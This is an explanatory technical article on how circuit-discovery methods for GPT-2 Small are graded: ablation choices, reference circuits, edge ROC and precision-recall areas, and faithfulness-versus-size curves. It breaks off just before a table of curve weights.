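# Scoring partial recovery of a known circuit: edge ROC curves and faithfulness-versus-size curves

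## Circuits, edges, ablation and reference circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the work is looking for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the model, made up of some of its parts and some of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers traced the early circuits in language models by hand, but algorithms now do much of the searching. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, counts thirteen such algorithms.

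*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuits returned by discovery algorithms vary with how one draws the graph, selects the connections and measures success. Comparing two algorithms therefore requires grading circuits that are partly right. One common way is to compare the returned connections with those of a reference circuit and plot the hits against the false alarms (an ROC curve). The other is to switch off everything outside the circuit and plot how much of the model's behaviour remains as the circuit grows.

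### The model as a graph

Most of this research uses GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a prompt, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's position separately. Each of these components takes its input from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to that sum.

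Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of every component in layers 1 to 8, not just those in layer 8. The computational graph therefore has an edge from each node to every node downstream of it. Its nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the prompt's initial embedding and the model's final output.

A head uses its input to form queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, and values, which it copies from there. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) therefore draws three edges from each earlier node into a head, as do most other papers. GPT-2 Small's twelve layers make 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each pair of layers contains 144 pairs of heads, and each pair of heads gets three edges. That comes to 28,512, the number of candidate edges in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a study of which heads feed which.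 Another 2,808 edges enter the heads from MLPs and from the embedding, 1,014 enter the MLPs, and 157 enter the output. The total is 32,491, the figure in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which many papers round to 32,000. Nearly nine in ten of these edges join two heads, so edge-by-edge grading on GPT-2 Small mostly grades head-to-head connections.

The number of edges depends on the chosen level of detail. When every token position gets its own copy of each node, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* counts about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 Small on one common task, and over 25 million for the larger Llama-3-8B. "1% of the edges" could therefore describe very different circuits in the two graphs.

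### The task and how to measure it

That common task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the model should continue with "John", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small does this, and their circuit has been a test case ever since.

They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 Small averaged a difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this kind, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

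The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full model's complete probability distribution over the next token with the circuit's. If the full model gives token *t* probability P(*t*) and the circuit gives it Q(*t*), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(*t*) · log(P(*t*)/Q(*t*)). It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree. Wang and colleagues found a few heads that lower the logit of the correct name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Leaving such a head out of the circuit raises the logit difference, as if the circuit had improved, but it also moves the circuit's output away from the model's, which raises the KL divergence. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the logit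 difference of a subgraph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single search, both above and below the full model's value. They recommend KL divergence as the least flawed of the measures they tried.

### Running a circuit

A circuit cannot run by itself, because its components take input from the whole stream. Researchers therefore run the full model and replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit with a substitute. This replacement is called ablation.

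Hanna and colleagues spell out the rule for the case where the substitutes come from a second prompt. First run the model on that second prompt and store every component's output; call the stored output of node *u* z′(*u*). Then run the model on the original prompt, and give each node *v* the input

Σ [ *i* · z(*u*) + (1 − *i*) · z′(*u*) ]

where the sum goes over all edges from an earlier node *u* into *v*, and *i* is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other. If every edge is in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the original prompt. If none is, it is the ordinary model on the second prompt.

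The term z(*u*) is the output of *u* during the current run. It generally differs from what *u* computes in the intact model, because *u* may itself have received some substitute signals. The rule applies to each edge separately, so the same head can pass its output from the current run to one later component and a stored output to another. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to prune edges but still tests its circuits by this kind of substitution.

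### Four kinds of ablation

The choice of substitute matters a good deal. Four are in common use:

| Ablation | What the later component receives | With the IOI prompt above |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The same zeros whatever the names |
| Mean | The earlier component's average output over a set of prompts | Its average over many such sentences with varied names |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | Its output on, say, "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom handed a ring to" |
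| Counterfactual | Its output on a fixed partner of this prompt | Its output on the same sentence with "Sally gave" in place of "Mary gave" |

Zero ablation is the simplest method and the hardest to justify. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a signal's usual size even when its content is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and replaced activations with their means instead. But a mean preserves information that its prompts share. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which is half of what is needed to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

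Resample and counterfactual ablation replace a component's output with one it really produces on another input, which is why Conmy and colleagues prefer substitutes from another prompt. (Papers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention, and usually call the second prompt "corrupted".) But an output from the wrong prompt gives later components false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing and separate it from deletion, where the model loses information it needed. In their toy example, a classifier has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component. Deleting the component's information should make the classifier answer fifty-fifty, but substituting the component's output on the other input makes it certain of the wrong answer, so the KL divergence is infinite.

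To see how much spoofing occurs in practice, Li and Janson searched for the constant substitute that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. For the median head or MLP on IOI, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By construction, the optimal constant can't do more damage than these three, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage measured by the older ablations comes from the substitute itself. Optimal ablation was much closer to counterfactual ablation, doing 89% as much damage, because the partner prompt shares most of its words with the original.

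Because of that resemblance, the ablated edges still carry some of the information the task needs. In the "Sally" version, John and Mary are still the two names in the first clause, so the ablated edges supply the candidate names and the circuit only has to indicate that Mary is the repeated one. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with random ones, which means the circuit has to supply the names as well, even though the model and the original sentence are the same. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task, so they fix the counterfactual for every prompt.

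A circuit that works under one ablation can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing a Python function's documentation, selected by replacing ablated values with those from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits drop to an accuracy of 0.00, while a third still reaches 0.92. *CircuitKIT* warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

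### From edge scores to a family of circuits

Most discovery methods give every edge a score for how much it matters, and a second step uses the scores to select a subgraph as the circuit. This step can keep every edge that scores above a threshold, or the *n* highest-scoring edges.

Both rules can leave nodes in the circuit with no incoming or no outgoing edges. An edge may score highly even though nothing in the circuit feeds the node it starts from, in which case that node receives only substitute signals and contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues prune both kinds of node. On a subject–verb agreement task, this pruning removed every edge from one method's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

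They therefore preferred a greedy search that begins at the output. Each step adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. After *n* steps, every node in the circuit has a path to the output, though some may lack a path from the input and need pruning. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the score. Ranking by the signed score would give circuits that perform better on the task but leave out the negative components.

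The user chooses the number *n* or the threshold, so a scoring method yields a family of circuits, from a handful of edges up to the full model. With top-*n* selection, each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Circuits from methods that run a new search for each setting may not have this property, and a looser setting can return a circuit that is both larger and worse. A comparison at one size could favor a method because of a lucky threshold, so both kinds of score usually cover many sizes. Mueller and colleagues, for instance, use ten, from 0.1% of the edges (about 32 in GPT-2 Small) to all of them.

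### The discovery methods

Exact edge patching, which Mueller and colleagues label EActP, ablates one edge at a time and records the change in the task measure. It needs a separate run of the model for every edge, and it can miss effects that appear only when several edges are ablated together.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. It ablates each edge in turn and removes it if the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold. Removed edges stay ablated during later tests, so the result can depend on the order of testing.

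Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with a gradient-based estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's signal, z′(*u*) − z(*u*), by the gradient of the task measure with respect to that signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield scores for all edges. The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. With KL divergence, this is always the case at the starting point, because the unablated model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value. To avoid this, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings (five in their experiments).

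The head importance score for pruning (HISP) is an older gradient estimate of the same type that ranks components instead of edges. Subnetwork Probing (SP) also works on components. It learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each one by training for both good performance and few components. Conmy and colleagues adapted both methods to circuit discovery by counting the edges between the remaining components.

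Learned edge masks apply SP's idea to edges. During training, each edge carries a mixture of its real and substitute signals, and the training objective rewards agreement with the full model and penalises the number of edges kept. Edge Pruning and Li and Janson's Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) are examples. Unlike EAP or exact edge patching, these methods evaluate many edges together.

### Reference circuits and the two questions

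Scoring an edge as right or wrong requires a reference circuit. Researchers identified some of these circuits by hand. To find the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the prompt. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The version that Conmy and colleagues use for scoring has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph.

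The circuit published by Wang and colleagues is remarkable work but an imperfect reference. They concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs for later, although the model fails at the task when they remove all MLPs after the first layer. An algorithm could therefore be scored as wrong for returning an MLP edge that does belong in the circuit, and Hanna and colleagues leave the MLPs out when they compare circuits with this one. The reference also includes backup heads, which take over only when other heads are ablated, so a method that tests edges one by one in an otherwise intact model is unlikely to rank their edges highly. Conmy and colleagues themselves expect the published circuits to contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

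The other source of reference circuits is a model built to contain a known circuit, either compiled from a program (Tracr) or trained to follow a chosen design (InterpBench). In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) see the lasting value of the ACDC paper more in the idea of automating circuit search and grading it against reference circuits than in the paper's algorithm.

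Comparing a subgraph's edges with those of a reference circuit shows whether it has the right edges. Comparing its behaviour with the model's requires no reference circuit. The two comparisons can disagree. A circuit that lacks one indispensable edge of the 1,041 has 99.9% of the reference edges but may fail at the task altogether. A circuit can also match the model's behaviour through the wrong mechanisms, and Li and Janson concede that their optimised ablations may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task.

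## What edge precision, recall and ROC area measure

Given a reference circuit, grading edges is a yes-or-no classification problem. Each edge in the graph is either in the reference or outside it, and a discovery method either returns it or doesn't. Conmy and colleagues framed it this way to ask whether a method finds the subgraph that performs the task and whether it leaves out components that play no part.

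Suppose a method returns 1,000 edges for IOI, and 500 of them are in the 1,041-edge reference. Precision is the share of returned edges that are in the reference, here 500/1,000, or 0.50. Recall is the share of reference edges that the method returned, here 500/1,041, or 0.48. The false-positive rate is the share of edges outside the reference that the method returned. GPT-2 Small has 31,450 such edges, so the rate is 500/31,450, or 0.016. The rate is low even though half the returned edges are wrong, because there are so many edges outside the reference and the method left most of them out.

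Structural Hamming distance is the number of wrong edges plus the number of missing ones, here 500 + 541 = 1,041. The empty circuit has the same distance because it misses all 1,041 reference edges. Adding a right edge to a circuit lowers the distance by one, and adding a wrong edge raises it by one. Any circuit with a precision of 0.5 therefore ties with the empty circuit, and any circuit with lower precision scores worse.

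*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to compare four methods on 17 InterpBench tasks. The methods average between 2.84 and 3.61 errors per circuit. An error count of 3 is hard to interpret without the size of the reference circuit, because it could be a small slip on a circuit of 30 edges or total failure on a circuit of three. The sum also doesn't show which kind of error a method makes, so the paper reports the split. Missing edges make up 81% of the errors for the main version of the paper's own method and 72% for EAP. A looser threshold might have recovered some of the missing edges.

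### The area under the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold on the edge scores adds more edges to the circuit. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, from the empty circuit at the bottom left to the full model at the top right. AUROC is the area under this curve.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge outranks a randomly chosen non-reference edge, with a tie counting as half. To see why, let P be the number of reference edges and N the number of non-reference edges. As we go down the ranking one edge at a time, each reference edge moves the curve up by 1/P, and each non-reference edge moves it right by 1/N. Each move right adds a strip of area 1/N wide and as tall as the recall so far, which is the share of reference edges that outrank that non-reference edge. The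 strips therefore add up to the share of all pairs, one reference edge and one non-reference edge, that the method puts in the right order. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ROC area does not depend on how large a circuit anyone would want to use. A reference edge ranked 3,000th is still above about nine-tenths of GPT-2 Small's edges, so it earns about nine-tenths of the credit of an edge ranked first.

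Average precision uses the same ranking but gives much less credit to that edge. It is the mean, over the P reference edges, of the precision of the circuit that ends at each one, and it approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random scores give a value of about P/(P + N), the share of all edges that are in the reference. That is 0.03 for IOI. It is below 0.01 for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, because that reference has only 262 edges. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore a stronger result on the greater-than task than on IOI.

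### A worked example

Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, and 100 of them are in the reference. Method A spreads the 100 reference edges evenly through its top 500, so every fifth edge in that range is correct. Method B ranks 70 reference edges first and scatters the other 30 evenly through the rest of the list.

Under Method A, the average reference edge ranks below about 200 of the 9,900 non-reference edges, or 2%, so AUROC is about 0.98. Under Method B, 70% of the reference edges rank above every non-reference edge, and the other 30% rank below half of them on average. AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

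Average precision reverses the order of the two methods. In Method A's ranking, the precision at every reference edge is 0.20, so the average is 0.20. In Method B's ranking, the precision is 1 at 70 of the reference edges, and the other 30 together add less than 0.01 to the average, which is about 0.71.

| | Method A | Method B | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
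| Reference edges in the top 100 | 20 | 70 | 1 |
| Structural Hamming distance of the top 100 | 160 | 60 | 198 |
| Reference edges in the top 500 | 100 | 71 | 5 |

Method B is better for finding a circuit of about the right size. Method A's top 100 edges are mostly wrong, and by structural Hamming distance they are worse than an empty circuit. But Method A is better for making a shortlist that a slower method could then prune, because its top 500 edges contain the whole reference. Getting the last few reference edges from Method B means searching almost the entire graph. The two ROC curves cross at about 350 edges, with Method B having the higher recall in smaller circuits and Method A in larger ones. Method A has the higher AUROC because nearly all of the horizontal axis lies beyond that point.

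The real graphs are just as imbalanced. A circuit no larger than the IOI reference can have at most 1,041 wrong edges, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.033. The remaining 97% of the horizontal axis covers only circuits larger than the reference.

### Easy negatives

AUROC also depends on how many obviously irrelevant edges the graph contains. If we add 10,000 such edges to the example and both methods rank them last, Method A's AUROC rises from about 0.98 to 0.99 and Method B's from 0.85 to about 0.925, even though neither method recovers the circuit any better. In general, adding *M* irrelevant edges that a method ranks last multiplies its 1 − AUROC by N/(N + *M*). Average precision, recall at a given size and structural Hamming distance don't change.

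Even a method that ranks the original 10,000 edges at random would get an AUROC of about 0.75 if it put the new edges last. An AUROC well above 0.5 may therefore show only that the method can separate live edges from dead ones.

Dead edges are common in circuit graphs, especially when each token position has its own copy of every node. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so signals at one position can't depend on later words. If a prompt and its counterfactual partner share their first nine tokens, as the "Mary gave" and "Sally gave" versions of the IOI prompt do, every signal at those nine positions is identical in both runs. Ablating an edge there changes nothing, and any method that relies on the difference between the two runs gives it a score of exactly zero. Such a method would also miss any reference edge at those positions, but it automatically classifies many irrelevant edges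 correctly.

When both methods rank the added edges last, the inflation halves the gap between Methods A and B, from 0.13 to about 0.065, but doesn't change which method scores higher. It does make it misleading to compare AUROC across tasks, models or levels of detail, or to take an AUROC of 0.95 to mean that a circuit is nearly complete.

### Drawing the curve from a few circuits

A method that scores every edge produces a full ROC curve. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing instead return one circuit per run, so a sweep over their settings gives only scattered points. Conmy and colleagues turn these points into a curve by following a 2006 introduction to ROC analysis by Tom Fawcett. They first discard every circuit for which another has at least as much recall and no more false positives, and is strictly better on one of the two. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier. They then join neighbouring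 points with pessimistic steps that run right and then straight up, as if all the wrong edges were added before any of the right ones. The empty circuit and the full graph serve as the end points, whether or not the method returned them.

The choice of line changes the area a lot when points are far apart. Suppose Method B from the example returned only its first 70 edges as a circuit, with a recall of 0.70 and no false positives. Pessimistic steps give an area of 0.70, a straight line to the full graph gives 0.85, and an optimistic step, which goes up before going right, gives 1.00. Tied scores cause the same problem, and Saito and Rehmsmeier report that plotting tools normally use either the average or the lower bound.

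Two points on an ROC plot can be joined by a straight line because any point on it can be reached by flipping a weighted coin to choose between the classifiers at its ends (Davis and Goadrich, 2006, *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*). On a precision-recall plot, the path between two points is curved, so a straight line gives the wrong area. In Davis and Goadrich's example, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a classifier finds 2% of the positives with no false positives. Interpolating correctly from that single point gives an area of 0.031, while straight lines give 0.50. This matters when computing a precision-recall area from a handful of circuits.

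Pessimistic steps are the cautious choice, but they lower the scores of methods with few points. A random method sampled at *k* evenly spaced sizes, counting the full graph as the last, scores 0.5 − 1/(2*k*) on average. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) follows Conmy and colleagues' procedure with ten sizes, from 10% to 100% of the nodes, so a random ranking would score about 0.45. With only one circuit, half the size of the full graph, it would score 0.25. An area below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a method is worse than chance.

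Selecting the Pareto frontier has the opposite effect. The selection uses the reference to decide which circuits to keep, so extra runs can raise the curve but never lower it. Random 1,000-edge circuits from the 10,000-edge graph contain ten reference edges on average, but the best of 32 will contain about 16, and the frontier keeps only that one. (In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues ran Subnetwork Probing at 32 settings.) Only methods that run a new search at each setting gain this advantage. When circuits are nested, as with top-*n* selection, a larger circuit never has lower recall than a smaller one, so the frontier can't favor lucky runs.

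Davis and Goadrich consider it methodologically incorrect to do something similar with ROC curves, which is to build the convex hull (the tightest outward-bulging line around the curve's points) from test data, because choosing the best points amounts to building a new classifier. They recommend choosing thresholds on separate tuning data and using them to draw the test curve. The equivalent for circuits would be to choose the settings on one task's reference and grade the method on another's.

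Long sweeps also affect the right-hand end of the curve. If a method's largest circuit is small, the curve is flat from that point to the edge of the plot, and the method loses all the area above the flat section. Conmy and colleagues note that runs keeping more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Those runs supplied most of the points on their frontiers, although the team didn't expect such large circuits to matter much for circuit discovery.

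### Signed and absolute scores

An edge score can be positive or negative, depending on whether the edge helps or hurts the task measure. Ranking by the signed score puts the edges of negative components at the bottom, below edges that do nothing, which lowers the AUROC if the reference includes them. If a tenth of the reference edges were negative, a method that scored all edges correctly but ranked them by signed value would have an AUROC of only 0.90. The IOI reference includes negative heads, so a signed ranking can't reach an AUROC of 1 on it.

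Taking the absolute value removes that limit but lets more irrelevant edges pass. Suppose the irrelevant edges have small random scores, spread evenly around zero, and every reference edge scores positive. At any positive threshold, the absolute value doubles the number of irrelevant edges that pass, because those with strongly negative scores now pass too. This doubles the gap between AUROC and 1, so an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.90. Which option scores better depends on whether the reference includes negative components.

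Conmy and colleagues tried a version of ACDC that keeps an edge if removing it noticeably changes the logit difference in either direction. On IOI, its ROC curve was worse than that of the ordinary logit-difference version, and both were worse than the version that uses KL divergence. A two-sided rule may keep many edges that merely disturb the output.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also affects a component's score. HISP takes the absolute value for each prompt and then averages, so a component that raises the measure by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 1. It would score 0 if HISP averaged first.

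### Turning node labels into edge labels

Conmy and colleagues converted the reference circuits from nodes to edges in much the same way as the results of HISP and Subnetwork Probing. Wang and colleagues' diagram of the IOI circuit has arrows between groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next. They also included all connections between these heads and the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had not traced. Each of the 26 heads shares at least one edge with each of the 12 MLPs, so these connections make up at least 312 of the 1,041 reference edges.

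The other references also involved judgement. The published greater-than circuit implies many edges into the queries of its middle-layer heads. Including them all would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by keeping only those from early MLPs.

The docstring circuit, from a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, shows how converting a circuit from heads to edges can change a method's score. Its discoverers tested eight heads with all their connections, or 464 of the model's 1,377 edges. They also suggested which individual connections mattered, but had no software to test them. Conmy and colleagues built their 37-edge reference from those suggestions. A node-based method that picked exactly the original eight heads would get a perfect score if graded on heads. Graded on edges, it would return all 464. Assuming these include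 the 37 in the reference, its recall would be 1, its precision 0.08 and its false-positive rate 0.32.

Conmy and colleagues therefore computed node-level ROC areas too, which they consider fairer to the node-based methods. Scoring nodes instead of edges raises the area for HISP, one of these methods, from 0.81 to 0.88 on the docstring task but lowers it from 0.79 to 0.67 on IOI.

Converting groups to edges also makes the edge labels dependent on one another. A method that misses one IOI head misses all of that head's edges, sometimes dozens, so the 1,041 labels provide far fewer than 1,041 independent pieces of evidence. A head in a large group or with many MLP connections affects the score more than a head with few connections.

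### How far random scores stray from 0.5

This dependence matters for judging whether an area differs from chance. If a method ranks edges completely at random, without ties, AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√[ (P + N + 1) / (12 · P · N) ]

This standard deviation is 0.009 for IOI, 0.018 for greater-than and 0.048 for the docstring reference. It depends mainly on the size of the reference, and stays above √(1/(12P)) however many irrelevant edges the graph has. One of Conmy and colleagues' compiled Tracr models has a reference of ten edges, so the standard deviation is at least 0.09, and a random ranking would score above 0.65 roughly one time in 20.

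The formula assumes that every edge gets an independent random score. A method that ranks heads at random and then converts the ranking to edges produces far fewer independent scores. For 26 reference heads among 144, the node-level standard deviation is 0.063, seven times the edge-level figure for IOI. The node-level figure is probably the better guide to how much such a method's edge area would vary by chance. The formula also doesn't cover comparisons between two methods that both beat chance. Whether 0.87 is better than 0.82 depends on how much each figure would change with new prompts, new training seeds or a slightly different reference, and measuring that requires repeated runs.

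### Precision-recall or ROC

Reference edges are rare, and machine-learning researchers have argued for two decades over whether to use ROC or precision-recall curves when positives are rare. In support of precision-recall, Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. Its precision is 0.6 if half the items are positive but 0.33 if only a quarter are, though its point on the ROC plot is the same. They conclude that ROC plots mislead readers about how many of a classifier's positive answers are correct. With the IOI reference, where 3% of edges are positive, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision below 0.05.

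Davis and Goadrich likewise hold that precision-recall curves are more informative when the classes are very uneven. They also prove that one method's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on the ROC plot if and only if the same is true on the precision-recall plot. This is because two circuits with equal recall contain the same number of right edges, so the one with fewer wrong edges has both the lower false-positive rate and the higher precision. The areas can rank two methods differently only if their curves cross, as they do for Methods A and B. In Davis and Goadrich's example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking has the lower ROC area (0.813 against 0.875) but a far higher precision-recall area (0.514 against 0.038).

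The main reply is *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), in which McDermott, Zhang and colleagues reject the widespread belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is simply the better measure when positives are rare. They found 424 papers that state this belief, 167 of them without a citation. The others most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve but never say that its area is the better summary.

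Their mathematical argument is about which mistakes each area penalizes most. A reference edge at rank *r* with *f* non-reference edges above it incurs a penalty of *f*/N under AUROC and *f*/*r* under average precision, and each area is 1 minus the average penalty over the reference edges. Method A's last reference edge, at rank 500, has 400 non-reference edges above it, so its penalty is 0.04 under AUROC and 0.80 under average precision. For one of Method B's scattered edges, near rank 5,000, the penalties are 0.50 and 0.98. Average precision therefore penalizes the edge at rank 500 nearly as much as the one near rank 5,000, while AUROC penalizes it little more than an edge at the top of the ranking.

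McDermott and colleagues also consider the smallest possible improvement, which is to swap two neighbouring edges that are in the wrong order. This always raises AUROC by the same amount, 1/(P·N), or about one millionth in the example. It raises average precision by 0.005 at the top of the list, but by about 0.00000003 near rank 5,000. They therefore recommend AUROC for comparing methods when nobody knows how people will use the results, and when missing a positive is especially harmful. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are harmful and people will examine only the top of the list, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests. They add that reporting both is fine.

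They also respond to the complaint that AUROC is misleadingly high when positives are rare. They argue that when comparing models, the height of a score doesn't matter as long as it rises for the right improvements. This fits the easy-negative example, where both areas rose and the order stayed the same. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know from a single score how good a circuit is.

Researchers doing circuit discovery want a small subgraph they can study, and every wrong edge wastes their time or leads to a wrong explanation. Missing a vital edge can also be a serious error, but AUROC is poorly suited to detecting it, since one edge among 1,041 can change the score by at most 0.001. The rarity of reference edges matters indirectly, because it puts all the circuits of a useful size in the first few percent of the ROC plot, where they contribute almost nothing to the area. Average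 precision is the better single number for comparing methods that are meant to return small circuits, and a large disagreement between it and AUROC suggests that the curves cross.

### Scoring the top of the ranking

A partial ROC area covers only the left end of the curve. Up to a false-positive rate of 0.01, which is 99 wrong edges in the example, average recall is about 0.12 for Method A and 0.70 for Method B. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe two related measures from work on early retrieval, where only the first results matter. ROC50 counts only the positives that come before the fiftieth false positive. The concentrated ROC curve keeps the whole horizontal axis but stretches its left end. With one of the settings they give, IOI circuits up to the size of the reference would take up about 21% of the axis instead of 3%. These measures require a choice of cut-off or amount of stretching, and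 a researcher who makes that choice after seeing the results can pick the one that makes a preferred method look better.

Precision at the reference size requires no such choice. It is the fraction of correct edges in a circuit with as many edges as the reference. Precision and recall are equal at this size, and easy negatives have no effect. Method A scores 0.20 and Method B 0.70. Also reporting recall at five times the reference size (1.00 for Method A, 0.71 for Method B) would show that the larger circuit recovers all the edges Method A missed but few of those Method B missed.

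The drawback is that the score depends on the size of the reference. For the docstring circuit, that would mean grading the top 37 edges under one reading of the published work and the top 464 under the other.

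## What the area under a faithfulness curve measures

Most circuits have no reference, so researchers measure how well they perform the task on their own. Mueller and colleagues put the result on a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

This is faithfulness, where *m* is the task measure, the logit difference in their benchmark. Under counterfactual ablation, the empty circuit is the model running on the partner prompt.

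The value of *m* at which f = 0 therefore depends on the partner prompt. In the benchmark, the partner prompt has a different correct answer from the original prompt, and *m* compares the two answers, so the empty circuit favours the wrong one. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the empty circuit's is −4. A circuit that reaches 2 has f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, and a circuit with no preference between the two answers has f = 0.5. If the partner prompt only removed information, so that the empty circuit scored 0, the circuit that reached 2 would have f = 0.5. Values of f from papers with different partner prompts aren't comparable, even when the model and the task are the same.

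### Two meanings of faithfulness

A faithfulness curve plots f against the share of the model's edges in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers mean two different things when they look for a faithful circuit. Some want the subgraph that makes the model do the task well. Others want the smallest subgraph that replicates the model's behaviour, failures included. One number can't serve both, because a circuit that outperforms the model is a success by the first standard and an error by the second. They therefore defined two areas. If C(*k*) is the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges, then

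CPR = ∫ f(C(*k*)) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C(*k*))| d*k*

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

If f never rises above 1, the two areas add up to 1, so either one determines the other. Where a circuit scores higher than the full model, f rises above 1, and the sum then exceeds 1 by twice the area that lies above the line at 1 and below the curve.

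That identity holds for a single family of circuits, but the benchmark's code builds two. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, according to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025). A method's CPR and CMD results therefore describe different circuits, although both are built from the same edge scores.

### Putting nodes and edges on one axis

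Some discovery methods select edges, while others select whole nodes or single dimensions of a node's output vector, which the benchmark calls neurons. The benchmark compares them by a weighted edge count, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, write as

|C| = Σ |N(*u*) ∩ N(C)| / |N(*u*)|

The sum is over the edges in the circuit. Here *u* is the node an edge starts from, N(*u*) is the set of neurons in that node, and N(C) is the set of neurons in the circuit. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all of its source node's neurons, and as a fraction if it keeps only some. If a circuit includes a node without specifying which of its edges, the count includes every outgoing edge of that node. Dividing the count by the number of edges in the graph gives the position on the horizontal axis.

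A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the queries, keys and values of later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the output. If an edge circuit uses five of these, they add five to its size. Including the head in a node circuit adds all 409, and including only 192 of the 768 dimensions of its output adds a quarter of that, or 102.25.

A first-layer head counts as 409 edges, or 1.26% of the graph, so a node circuit limited to 1% of the edges can't include one. A last-layer head counts as only two edges. Counting every edge is reasonable, because a node circuit does let the signal through on all those connections and so is a less specific claim. But it puts node-based methods at a disadvantage on tasks that depend on early heads.

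### Where the area comes from

The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes. To compute the area under the curve, it joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the trapezoids underneath (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*). Each measured value's weight is therefore half the distance between its two neighbours. The 20% circuit, for instance, has neighbours at 10% and 50%, so its weight is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The two end points have only one neighbour each, so their weight is half the distance to it.

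The table gives all ten weights, along with the weights the same sizes would have on a logarithmic axis of total length 1.

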